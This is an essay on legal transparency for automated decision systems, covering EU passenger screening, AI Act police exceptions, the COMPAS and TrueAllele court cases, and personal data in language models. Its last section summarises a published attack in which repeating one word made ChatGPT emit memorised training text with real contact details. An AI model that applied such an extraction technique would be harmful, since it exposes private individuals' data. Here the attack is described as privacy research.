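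The fourth row is the hardest to apply. The passenger has to understand enough to decide whether to sue, yet the police may keep the list of criteria from her. They could tell the nurse that software had compared her booking with patterns typical of drug couriers and that an employee had reviewed the result. That explanation would let her argue that she is not a courier, but she could hardly judge from it whether the criteria discriminate, and the CJEU wanted her to be able to challenge discriminatory criteria.

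In court, the passenger is entitled to see more than BA was, which is surprising because disclosure could easily help people evade the screening. Couriers who know the criteria can buy their tickets earlier and check in a suitcase. A smuggling ring could even send someone with clean luggage, have him sue if the police act against him, and read the criteria in the court file. The CJEU allows the criteria to be withheld only where there is a threat to state security. The duty to update the criteria limits the damage, since those disclosed in a trial two years later may no longer be in use.

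Few passengers will get that far, because they need a decision to challenge. Passengers whom the reviewers clear have no such decision, and usually no reason to suspect that the software flagged them. Someone whose suitcase the police search may assume the check was random. So only insiders and the supervisory authority are likely to discover that the criteria keep selecting the wrong people. The judges evidently saw this, as they required that the unit, its data protection officer and the authority have the staff and equipment they need for their reviews.

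If the police ask the unit for a particular passenger's data after the journey, a court or an independent authority must normally approve the request first. The directive had required this only for data more than six months old, but the CJEU extended the requirement to newer data, except in urgent cases. In a criminal case, whoever approves the request may not be involved in the investigation.

### Police exceptions in the AI Act

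The AI Act similarly relies on supervisors for many other kinds of police software. It requires providers of most high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them, to register in an EU database. Under Article 49, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section, which only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these systems can access.

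The entries in this section are also shorter. Statewatch's *Annex II*, which reproduces the list of required information, marks what entries for police and border systems may omit. A provider does not have to describe the data its system uses or the system's operating logic, and a police force does not have to summarise its assessment of the risks to fundamental rights. Fear of a leak might explain these omissions, but the danger of warning suspects does not, because suspects cannot read the section. A supervisor therefore has to request the documents to learn what they could read in the entry for a recruitment tool.

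The act also limits what people learn directly. From December 2027, Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. For law enforcement, Article 13 of the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead, so national law can allow the police to delay or omit the notice.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has also required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system or when software is reading their emotions. Both duties have an exception for systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. Some such exception is unavoidable, because a program that poses as a buyer of stolen credit cards would be useless if its targets were told that it was an AI system.

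The exception's scope is more debatable. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, quoted by the blogger ava, also applied it to security companies and financial institutions, provided that the law authorises their use of the system and protects third parties. Since the exception depends on legislation, each country can widen it by passing a new law. EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* urges Slovenia not to do so.

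Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI. In principle, this would go further than the Law Enforcement Directive, whose right of access does not include the logic involved. But Article 86 does not apply where EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, makes an exception, so a government could exempt its police. A complete exemption would be hard to reconcile with the passenger judgment, under which people must be able to understand how the criteria work before they decide whether to sue.

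### When the authority is the only check

There is a good case for these exceptions. A public list of which forces can search recorded video for faces would help burglars choose areas where police could not identify them this way. Under Article 74, the data protection authority or an equally independent body still supervises police software, with the same inspection powers that apply to other high-risk systems. Police forces that use face recognition on recorded footage must also report on its use every year, though they may leave out sensitive operational data.

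*Automating Authority*, a report by Statewatch, which monitors policing and civil liberties in Europe, argues that turning detection techniques into state secrets "simply increases impunity". It also traces some of the exceptions to police lobbying. In a document Statewatch obtained, the European Clearing Board, an informal body set up by senior police officers, credits its own lobbying with "important changes in the Council position", including on the mandatory publication of police AI systems. This proves that the police wanted the exceptions, but not that they need them.

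Supervision may not be ready in time. Member states had to name their authorities and contact points by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). This is only a rough sign of delay, because a country missing from the list may still have a working police supervisor.

The 2026 amendment to the act also divides supervision between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office now supervises companies that build systems on their own general-purpose models. If a company sells such a system to a police force, the AI Office supervises the company and the national authority supervises the force. The national authority remains responsible for systems that the police develop themselves.

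A bigger problem is that authorities rarely discover faults on their own. They often act on complaints or, as in Sweden, on press reports. Few people will complain about police software if they receive no notice of it, and reporters will write few stories if they cannot look up which systems exist. The authority would then have to decide for itself where to look, with the same staff who answer requests like BA's.

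Authorities could publish figures that help people judge their work without identifying anyone. An official document showed that at least five in six passenger matches were wrong, which gave the CJEU a reason to insist on careful human review without alerting any smugglers. OCIP could publish how many of its checks led the police to correct or delete something. BA would still not know what happened to his own file, but he would know whether such checks usually change anything.

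## Secret software in American criminal trials

In American criminal trials, the secret usually belongs to a private company whose software the state has used. European police may keep a file secret to avoid warning a suspect, but an American defendant already knows the accusation. The defendant has no federal law comparable to the GDPR, which a European can cite when turned down by a bank, and has to rely on the constitutional right to due process and the courts' rules of evidence.

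### The risk scores in Eric Loomis's file

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included Loomis's results from COMPAS, a risk assessment program made by Northpointe.

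COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from 1 to 10: offending before trial, committing any new crime and committing a violent one. Wisconsin's corrections department chose it to help decide how to supervise and treat offenders. The scores compare a person with a group, so someone young and unemployed who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision can score high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence.

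Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge told him that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and his record. He received two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the scores because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected his appeal in July 2016, for reasons set out in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016).

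### What Loomis could check

Loomis had the same report as the judge. It contained his scores and a list of 21 questions with the answers COMPAS had used, for instance that police had arrested him 12 times. He could point out wrong answers, but he did not know how much each answer counted or how the program turned the answers into a score. The two sides even disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared him with other men.

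Bradley distinguished the case from earlier ones in which judges had relied on reports that defendants were not allowed to read. Loomis had read his report and could use other facts to argue that the scores were wrong. Reading the report helps a defendant catch false answers, but not a faulty calculation. If a programming mistake made COMPAS count every arrest twice, all 21 answers would still be correct, but the score would be too high, and neither Loomis nor the judge could notice.

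The justices did not understand the calculation either. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked but received few answers. Northpointe had offered a brief on the program's history and accuracy, but the court refused it without giving a reason. Abrahamson thought this was a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get".

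### Warnings in place of disclosure

The court did not order Northpointe to disclose anything, but it limited how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. In addition, any report with a COMPAS assessment has to warn the judge of five things:

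1. Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
2. The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals.
3. Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet checked its accuracy for Wisconsin's population.
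5. Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer of COMPAS did not design it for sentencing.

The warnings advise judges to be cautious but don't indicate whether a score may be too high or too low. A judge who learns that an undisclosed formula rated the defendant 8 out of 10 cannot tell whether the right number is 6 or 10. The duty to give independent reasons also makes a score hard to challenge on appeal, since a judge can nearly always point to the offence and the defendant's record. Loomis lost partly because the trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

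### Matching COMPAS with two facts

Researchers have tested how much COMPAS's secret formula improves predictions. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), used records of about 7,200 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which included their COMPAS scores and whether police had arrested them again within two years. They recruited people online and showed them short descriptions of 1,000 of these defendants, giving each defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal history. Twenty people made a prediction about each defendant, and the majority was right in 67 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and the number of previous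 convictions was also right for about 67 percent of defendants.

The participants learned after each answer whether it was right. In a 2020 follow-up, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues found that people did worse without that feedback. This weakens the comparison with human judgment but not the one with the two-fact formula.

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tried to reconstruct COMPAS from the Florida records. Northpointe had disclosed that its violence score was a weighted sum of factors, and had named the factors but not the weights. When the researchers plotted scores against age, the lowest scores at each age followed a curve, whereas a fixed weight on age would have produced a straight line. After subtracting the effect of age, they found little sign that the scores depended on race beyond its links with age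 and criminal history. They also found people with long criminal records and surprisingly low scores, which they suspected came from errors in the data. Their reconstruction was partial because they lacked many of the questionnaire answers, and the company disputed it.

These studies suggest that the secret formula adds little predictive value, since a court could get the same accuracy from two facts it already knows. But a simple model cannot replace disclosure in an individual case, because two formulas that are each correct for 65 people in 100 may be wrong about different people. Loomis needed to know how the formula in his file was applied to his answers.

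### How software interprets a DNA mixture

In other cases, software produces the evidence that links a defendant to a crime. Laboratories compare DNA at a standard set of locations, each called a locus. A person has at most two variants at each locus, one from each parent, so a stain from one person is fairly easy to compare with a suspect's DNA. If several people have handled a gun, the laboratory may find five variants at one locus without knowing which came from the same person, and some people's variants may be missing.

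Programs for such mixtures calculate a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the mixture if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the mixture if an unrelated person contributed instead

A ratio of 1,000 means that the mixture is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in it than if it is not, not that the odds of guilt are 1,000 to 1. Broadly, the program calculates a ratio for each locus and multiplies them. In a hypothetical case, ratios of 20, 10 and 0.1 at three loci give an overall ratio of 20. The third ratio is below 1, so it counts against the suspect having contributed.

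### The hidden function in New York's program

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed its own program for analysing DNA mixtures, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in thousands of prosecutions. The office fought to keep the source code secret until a federal judge upheld a subpoena for it. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer, examined the code, and the news organisation ProPublica later obtained an order making it public.

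According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), which relied heavily on this episode, FST contained a function that dropped a locus from the calculation if the frequencies of the variants there added up to more than 0.97. The program did not alert the analyst when this happened, and the published descriptions and validation material omitted the function.

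The function may have had a sensible purpose, because variants that common fit almost anyone and so reveal little about who left the DNA. But dropping a locus changes the result. In the invented example, removing the third locus would raise the total from 20 to 200, while removing a locus with a ratio above 1 would lower it. Two computer experts who advised the New Jersey court, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, reported that the function tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. An article the judges cited suggests that the function was added after a validation study, which would mean the study had tested a different calculation. After the disclosure, the office announced that it would phase out FST.

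### State v. Pickett

On 16 April 2017 two men fired into a group of people in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara nearby and found two guns and a ski mask along their escape routes. Analysts using traditional methods linked Pickett to the mask but could not interpret the DNA on the guns. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a company in Pittsburgh, whose program TrueAllele identified Pickett as a source of DNA on one gun and the mask. TrueAllele did not link Ferrara to any of the samples.

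At the time, New Jersey's criminal courts admitted new scientific evidence only if the relevant scientific fields generally accepted the method. To challenge TrueAllele on this point, Pickett's lawyers requested its source code before cross-examining Mark Perlin, co-founder of the company that makes it. Perlin objected that the program had about 170,000 lines, which would take a person eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. He also said that more than thirty validation studies and publications were available, and that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and could profit from the code.

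The trial judge refused the request, but the Appellate Division reversed in February 2021. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need may see the source code of novel DNA software, along with its design documents, bug reports and change logs. The trial judge has to consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's intellectual property, and anything else relevant. The Appellate Division reasoned that intellectual property law is meant to stop competitors from stealing secrets, not to keep relevant information from a defendant.

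Eighteen courts had already refused to allow an independent evaluation of TrueAllele's code. The Appellate Division compared this line of decisions to a house of cards, because later courts had relied on a Pennsylvania ruling from 2012. Only two validation studies existed at the time of that ruling, and Perlin had written or co-written both.

### What reviewers may do under a protective order

A protective order lets one side examine confidential material under conditions the court sets. Pickett's trial judge in the Superior Court of New Jersey issued one, the *Protective Order for Litigation Involving Trade Secrets*, on 1 March 2021. Its terms are less strict than those Cybergenetics had first offered.

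| Subject | Cybergenetics' first offer | The court's order |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see the code | An expert witness for the defence | Defence lawyers, and experts once the company has had 14 days to object |
| Supervision | A company representative and constant video recording | The company may watch, but only to prevent copying |
| Notes and copies | Handwritten notes, which the company would collect | No electronic copies, but limited paper extracts for court filings and expert reports |
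| Penalty for a breach | $1 million automatically | No fixed sum |

The code stays on a secured computer without internet access. Experts must list their clients from the past five years and may not have worked for a competitor. If the company objects to an expert, it must prove that the risk outweighs the defence's need. Anyone who sees the code is barred from working on patents related to TrueAllele until two years after the case ends, and the defence must return or destroy the material within 60 days of the case ending.

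Under this order, an expert can search the code for a function like the one in FST, print the relevant lines and describe them in a sealed report. Searching weakens Perlin's estimate of eight and a half years, since nobody needs to read every line to find out how the program treats common variants. But the order does not mention running the code, which Adams considered necessary for a rigorous inspection, and it does not let Pickett himself see the code. He is still better off than a complainant in a closed review under EU law, because his own expert can examine it.

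The experts may not use what they learn outside Pickett's case. If they found a serious error, people convicted in other TrueAllele cases would not learn of it unless a court changed the order or the error came out in open court. By contrast, anyone can read FST's code, and Civio hopes to make the same possible for the software behind Spain's electricity discount program.

Cybergenetics' list of rulings, *TrueAllele Source Code*, shows no further step in Pickett's case after the state asked for leave to appeal on 22 March 2021. The company has since relaxed some of its terms, and its *Access to TrueAllele Casework Software by Legal Teams* (2023) allows reviewers to type notes on a company computer. They must still work under supervision and pay all costs, and the company decides whether to disclose anything.

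### Can validation studies replace the code?

Cybergenetics maintains that testing TrueAllele is a better check than reading its code. In a validation study, a laboratory may mix DNA from known people, run the program on the mixture, and see whether it includes those people and excludes others. The main American guidelines for validating such programs require tests but not a code review.

The record of STRmix, a rival program, supports the company's view. The Appellate Division cited errors in STRmix as proof that outside experts need the code, but elsewhere in the judgment it acknowledged that testing had found the errors first. Two weeks after the ruling, STRmix (2021) published a correction, objecting that several briefs in the case had misdescribed its software.

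FST supports the opposite view, because it went through multiple validation studies and its hidden function came to light only when outsiders saw the code. A validation study shows how a program performs on samples like those tested, so if no mixture in the study has a locus above 0.97, the study cannot show what the program does with one. The results also apply only to the version tested. Upturn (2020), an organisation that works on technology and justice, told the court that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the state had cited.

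The judges also doubted that the studies were independent. Of 36 validation studies, seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of these and had advised on the seventh.

Likelihood ratios are unusually hard to test because there is no true value to compare them with. A laboratory can check a breathalyser against a blood sample, but no measurement shows that a ratio should have been 20 and not 200. Testers can still check the ratios statistically. If a program is sound, no more than about one in 1,000 people whose DNA is not in a mixture should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. If more of them do, the program overstates the evidence. This works well for ratios in the thousands, but nobody has enough DNA profiles to count how often such people get a ratio in the trillions.

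### Wexler's argument against a privilege

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that criminal courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege at all. A privilege is a right to withhold relevant evidence, like the one that protects conversations between lawyers and clients. Without the trade secret privilege, a defendant would still have to show that the information is relevant, and the judge could still issue a protective order. Wexler does not claim that companies should have to publish their code.

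The trade secret privilege requires a defendant to prove a greater need for the code, which is difficult when he has not seen it. In the Californian case of Martell Chubbs, a trial judge granted access to TrueAllele's code, but an appeal court overturned the decision in January 2015. Wexler criticises the appeal ruling for bringing the privilege into criminal cases.

She argues that the risk of copying is lower in criminal cases than in civil lawsuits between competitors, because defendants are unlikely to compete with the companies that make the software. Even in those civil lawsuits, courts routinely let each side's experts inspect secret code under protective orders. She also expects companies to overuse a privilege once they have it, and thinks it unfair to protect their business interests more strongly than the sensitive information that other people have to disclose in criminal cases.

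Developers reply that code is valuable to competitors and that no court can undo a leak. They have a point when access becomes routine, because each additional expert adds some risk and the company has to host every inspection. These are good reasons to impose conditions like those in Pickett's order and to let an expert's findings be used in later cases, which would reduce the number of inspections, but they do not justify refusing access altogether. At the hearing in Pickett's case, New Jersey's attorney general conceded that disclosure would not prejudice the state.

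### The Third Circuit's ruling of 2026

On 26 March 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeal court, upheld a refusal to give Hunter Anderson the source code of TrueAllele, the DNA analysis software used in his case (Bove, 2026, *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*). Police had found a gun in a bag that also held Anderson's ID, and TrueAllele calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion for his DNA on the gun. After he was refused the code, Anderson pleaded guilty on condition that he could appeal.

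Federal judges assess whether a method is reliable, partly by considering whether others can test it. The defence had received TrueAllele's algorithm, a computer running the program, about 27,000 other DNA profiles and a log of changes to the code. Bove considered this enough and called the request for the code a "fishing expedition". He also held that only acceptance by forensic DNA specialists counts, not acceptance by software engineers. The New Jersey judges had held that software engineers' acceptance counts too. This largely explains the different results, because forensic scientists validate a program by testing it, while software engineers also examine its code.

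The defence argued that programs contain an average of six errors per thousand lines of code. That would mean about 1,000 errors in 170,000 lines, but an average does not show that any of them affects a result. Bove pointed out that one of Anderson's experts had seen the code in an earlier case, *United States v. Ellis*, and had not named a specific fault in it. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania (2021) had ordered disclosure in that case, quoting the Pickett judgment. But the expert had seen less of the code than he wanted and was bound by a protective order, from which Anderson's lawyers had not sought relief. It is therefore unclear whether he had found no faults or was not free to disclose them.

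Bove also relied on five other programs that Cybergenetics had run on the same data, which he said had produced similar ratios. *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, a Forensic Magazine article in which TrueAllele's developer defends testing over code review, lists the five results as 1.71 thousand, 2.30 thousand, 111 million, 2.56 trillion and 17.2 trillion. All five link Anderson to the gun, but the highest is about ten billion times the lowest. The developer says the two most powerful programs gave the results in the trillions. The comparison is good evidence that Anderson's DNA was on the gun, but much weaker evidence for the 11.5 trillion figure.

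The same problem affects the error rate. A study by Perlin and Virginia's forensic department had found false matches in 0.005 percent of comparisons. For a ratio as high as Anderson's, the government's expert estimated the risk of a false match at one in 146 trillion. Nobody could establish that figure by counting errors, so it depends on the program's mathematical model. The defence wanted the code to check whether the program applied that model correctly.

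A Georgia trial court also refused Royheem Deeds access to the code in February 2026. The *Order Regarding TrueAllele Admissibility* in his case explains that Georgia adopted the federal test for expert evidence in 2022. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than fifty rulings that admitted TrueAllele and nine appeals, all of which upheld its reliability. The count evidently leaves out Pickett's appeal, which concerned access to the code. Pickett's victory may also carry less weight in New Jersey now, because in 2023 the state's Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test for criminal cases with one closer to the federal standard.

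Access to code would not solve every problem with this evidence. *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a page by the defence lawyers' association NACDL, describes a 2025 case in which a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six biological relatives had used. The judge found that the laboratory was not equipped for such a complex mixture and that the government had not given the laboratory the facts it needed. The government has appealed.

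### The bill on forensic algorithms

Congress could settle whether defendants in federal cases get access to such software. Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but it did not pass. The bill would prevent companies from using trade secrecy to withhold evidence from defendants, though judges could still issue protective orders. Defendants would get the source code and a version of the program they could run.

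The bill would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set standards for forensic software and create a testing programme. In a 2024 review, which Bove discusses, NIST found too little public data for outsiders to assess DNA mixture programs independently. Its testing programme could provide one such assessment for all defendants, including those whose lawyers cannot afford an expert to read the code.

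## Personal data in large language models

SCHUFA knew its own weights and New York's laboratory had the code of its DNA program, so both disputes were about who else could see them. The developer of a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may withhold the training text as a trade secret, but may also be unable to say what information the model contains about a particular person.

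### Notices that few people can use

Privacy notices are a poor guide even to ordinary websites, whose owners know what data they collect. In *Decoding the Legalese*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used software to extract every statement about data use from 10,000 English-language privacy policies and link it to the data it covered. About half of the statements applied to all the data a company collects. Of the statements about particular data, 56.5 percent did not make clear which data they covered. Broader policies were not clearer (correlation −0.1).

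The 56.5 percent is approximate, because people who judged a sample of the same statements without seeing the software's answers agreed with it only 67 percent of the time on whether the data were clearly specified. But if trained readers disagree about which data a sentence covers, a customer is unlikely to do better.

Privacy policies are also hard to read. PolicyDB's *Overall Statistics* (2026), based on a crawl of about 17,000 websites between May and October, reports a median policy length of 1,316 words. The median English policy scored 37.4 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text and scores below 50 usually count as difficult.

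Language model developers write privacy policies that are long and hard to read. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 versions from nine developers. They averaged 3,346 words, which takes about 14 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. That is 53.6 percent longer than the average software policy of 2019. Policies in general may have grown since then, so AI may not account for all of the extra length. By 2025, understanding the median policy required almost four years of college. Three-quarters of the sentences contained a vague word such as "might", but ordinary software policies were nearly as vague in 2021.

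In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, launched a coordinated review of the transparency duties under Articles 12 to 14 of the GDPR. According to the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026), 25 authorities would contact controllers in different sectors, compare their findings in the second half of the year and then draft a joint report. Brandenburg's authority chose to review recruitment agencies. Such a review can establish whether a company has told people what it knows about its use of their data, but it is less helpful when the company lacks that knowledge.

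### From a newspaper article to a chatbot's answer

Suppose a local newspaper reported in 2019 that a plumber gave evidence at a fraud trial. Years later, a landlord using a letting agency's chatbot, which runs on another company's model, reads that the plumber was convicted of the fraud and hires someone else.

Developers first collect text from an enormous number of web pages, without contacting the people mentioned in them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told Italy's data protection authority that over 99 percent of the data for its models' initial training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a freely available archive of web pages. It also said that it could not exclude personal information in advance, because the model needed it to learn how language works. A developer that has no contact details for the people mentioned can reasonably claim Article 14's exception for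 disproportionate effort, provided that it publishes the required information instead. Tao and colleagues found that Anthropic had renamed its notice on model training a "Non-user Privacy Policy", so non-users who look for it can at least see that it concerns them.

The second step was training. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. It compares this prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Like every other passage, the article about the trial changed a great many weights by tiny amounts. Unlike a bank's customer file, the model has no row for the plumber that anyone could look up, correct or delete.

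The third step was generating the answer. The software usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. If the model falsely describes the plumber as convicted in one answer out of four, an inspector who asks once has a 75 percent chance of missing the error, and one who asks ten times has a 94 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The second figure assumes that the wording of the question makes no difference, although it often does.

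In the last step, deployment, the letting agency can see its own instructions to the chatbot and the conversations, but not the training data, and often not the weights. Any audit rights in its contract cover the developer's handling of those conversations, but not the training, for which the developer is itself the controller. Tao and colleagues also found that DeepSeek's policy did not cover applications that others had built on its platform, and that Anthropic's did not apply where Anthropic only processed data for another company.

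| Step | What the plumber cannot find out | What the letting agency cannot find out | What the supervisory authority cannot find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Which developers copied the article | Which web pages the developer used | Whether the article was in the data, unless the developer kept a searchable copy |
| Training | What the model would say about him because of the article | Whether the model holds anything about him | The same, even with a full copy of the weights |
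| Answering | What the chatbot tells other people | What it will answer next time | How often the claim appears, unless it runs many tests |
| Deployment | Which companies use the model | Whether the mistake comes from the model or from its own instructions | Which other companies' chatbots repeat the mistake |

The GDPR's right to an explanation may not help a plumber whom a landlord passes over after asking a chatbot about him. The right covers automated decisions, and a chatbot's answer counts as one only if somebody draws strongly on it, as the CJEU held about SCHUFA's credit scores. The plumber would first have to find out why the landlord chose someone else. If he did, the developer could not refuse to explain on the ground that its software is too complicated, since the CJEU rejected that argument in the Austrian credit case.

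### What OpenAI offers instead of a correction

The privacy organisation noyb has brought two complaints about false statements by ChatGPT. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth the chatbot kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers about the complainant only by blocking all information about them. In reply to an access request, OpenAI did not disclose what data it held about the complainant or where the data came from.

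The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, was about a man who ChatGPT said had murdered two of his children. The chatbot invented the crime but gave the correct number and sex of his children and the correct name of his home town. After an update, ChatGPT began searching the web for information about people and stopped repeating the story. Noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model, and that the man had no way to check.

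In November 2023, OpenAI told Italy's data protection authority that it corrected mistakes where possible, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). If that was not enough, it said, it kept the personal information out of the answers. It said it had also trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, except about public figures.

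Neither fine-tuning a model nor blocking a person's name is quite what the GDPR means by correction. If fine-tuning cut a false claim about a plumber from 25 percent of answers to 2 percent, 20 out of every 1,000 people who asked about him would still read it. Blocking his name would stop the claim entirely, but it would also suppress true statements and might affect other people with the same name. A block is probably the better result for most people, because few of them need a chatbot to discuss them, but a politician or an author would lose more.

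Other developers promise even less. According to Tao and colleagues, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, said in its policy that it would make "reasonable efforts" to correct inaccurate personal data in answers, but that correction "may not be feasible".

### Italy's fine and why a court annulled it

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, began its investigation after a bug on 20 March 2023 let ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. On 30 March it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. In April it agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. OpenAI had to publish a notice for users and non-users, let both groups object to the use of their data for training, and give people a way to have false information corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted.

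Because notifying people individually was impossible, the Garante also required OpenAI to run a campaign in Italian newspapers, on radio and television and online, telling people that the company had probably collected their data. OpenAI placed an interview and advertisements in newspapers without first agreeing the content with the Garante, which considered the company's further plans unlikely to reach enough people.

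The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December. In the subtitle of *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, Chiara (2025) asked whether this was the last episode of the saga. The authority found that OpenAI had not reported the March bug to it, had not identified a legal basis for training before starting it, had not checked users' ages and had not run the campaign as ordered. It also objected to the privacy policy in force in March 2023, which was available only in English and gave non-users no information about the training. The authority ordered a new campaign, this time lasting six months.

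OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the Tribunale di Roma, a court of first instance, suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the Garante's decision, finding that the Garante was no longer the competent authority when it issued the fine (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). For cross-border processing, the GDPR gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main or only establishment in the EU. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but the Irish authority recognised its Dublin subsidiary as one on 15 February 2024, nine months before the fine.

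The Garante had sent Ireland the files on ongoing violations and kept those on violations it regarded as finished. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. Following a 2019 EDPB opinion, she held that responsibility can pass to another authority at any time before a final decision, and noted that other national authorities had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland. She did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal. One of them concerned Article 14(5), so there is still no ruling on whether the exception for disproportionate effort covers text collected from the web.

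It is uncertain who will now decide the case. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, presumes that the Irish authority will take it up. Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga criticise the judgment in *Establish, Then Escape?*. They argue, according to the summary in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), that the judge took the case away from Italy without holding that Ireland has power over conduct before February 2024. If Ireland has none, no authority can rule on how OpenAI treated people at ChatGPT's launch, and other companies could escape pending cases by setting up a European subsidiary in time. As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court.

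Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the Garante's decision the only final one on ChatGPT in Europe, and reports that the Garante removed it from its website after the suspension. Copies available elsewhere contain some of the most detailed public statements about how OpenAI handled personal data, although the published text omits parts of the company's answers, including a passage on filtering after training.

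### Does the model itself contain personal data?

If a language model's weights contain personal data about someone, anyone who keeps a copy of the model is processing those data and needs a legal basis. This includes a company that runs a freely downloadable model on its own server. The person could then demand access to the data about them in the weights, as well as in the training text and the model's answers.

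Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper of July 2024 that a language model does not contain personal data. It reasoned that training breaks a name into tokens that mean nothing individually, and that the weights record only general relationships between tokens. It accepted that models sometimes repeat training text, but did not think this proved the text was stored, since extracting it can take special attacks. On this view, people can exercise their rights over the data entered into a system and the answers it gives, but not over the model. A company could also lawfully use a model whose developer broke the law in training it.

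The EDPB took a different position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. It held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract the personal data of people in the training set, or obtain it through ordinary questions, even by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. If a model is not anonymous and its developer trained it unlawfully, a company that deploys it should have checked how it was made.

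Whether a language model contains personal data should depend on whether someone can extract the data with reasonable effort, because the GDPR's definition of personal data applies regardless of how they are stored. The Hamburg data protection authority is right that nobody can open a model and find a file on a particular person. But an encrypted address book also looks meaningless, and it contains personal data for anyone who has the key. Evidence shows that extraction from language models is sometimes possible. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to reproduce training text, including real people's contact details.

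*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues from evidence of memorisation that models can themselves be personal data. Memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data and the length of the prompt. A celebrity's biography, which appears on thousands of pages, is therefore much more likely to be memorised than a single article about a witness.

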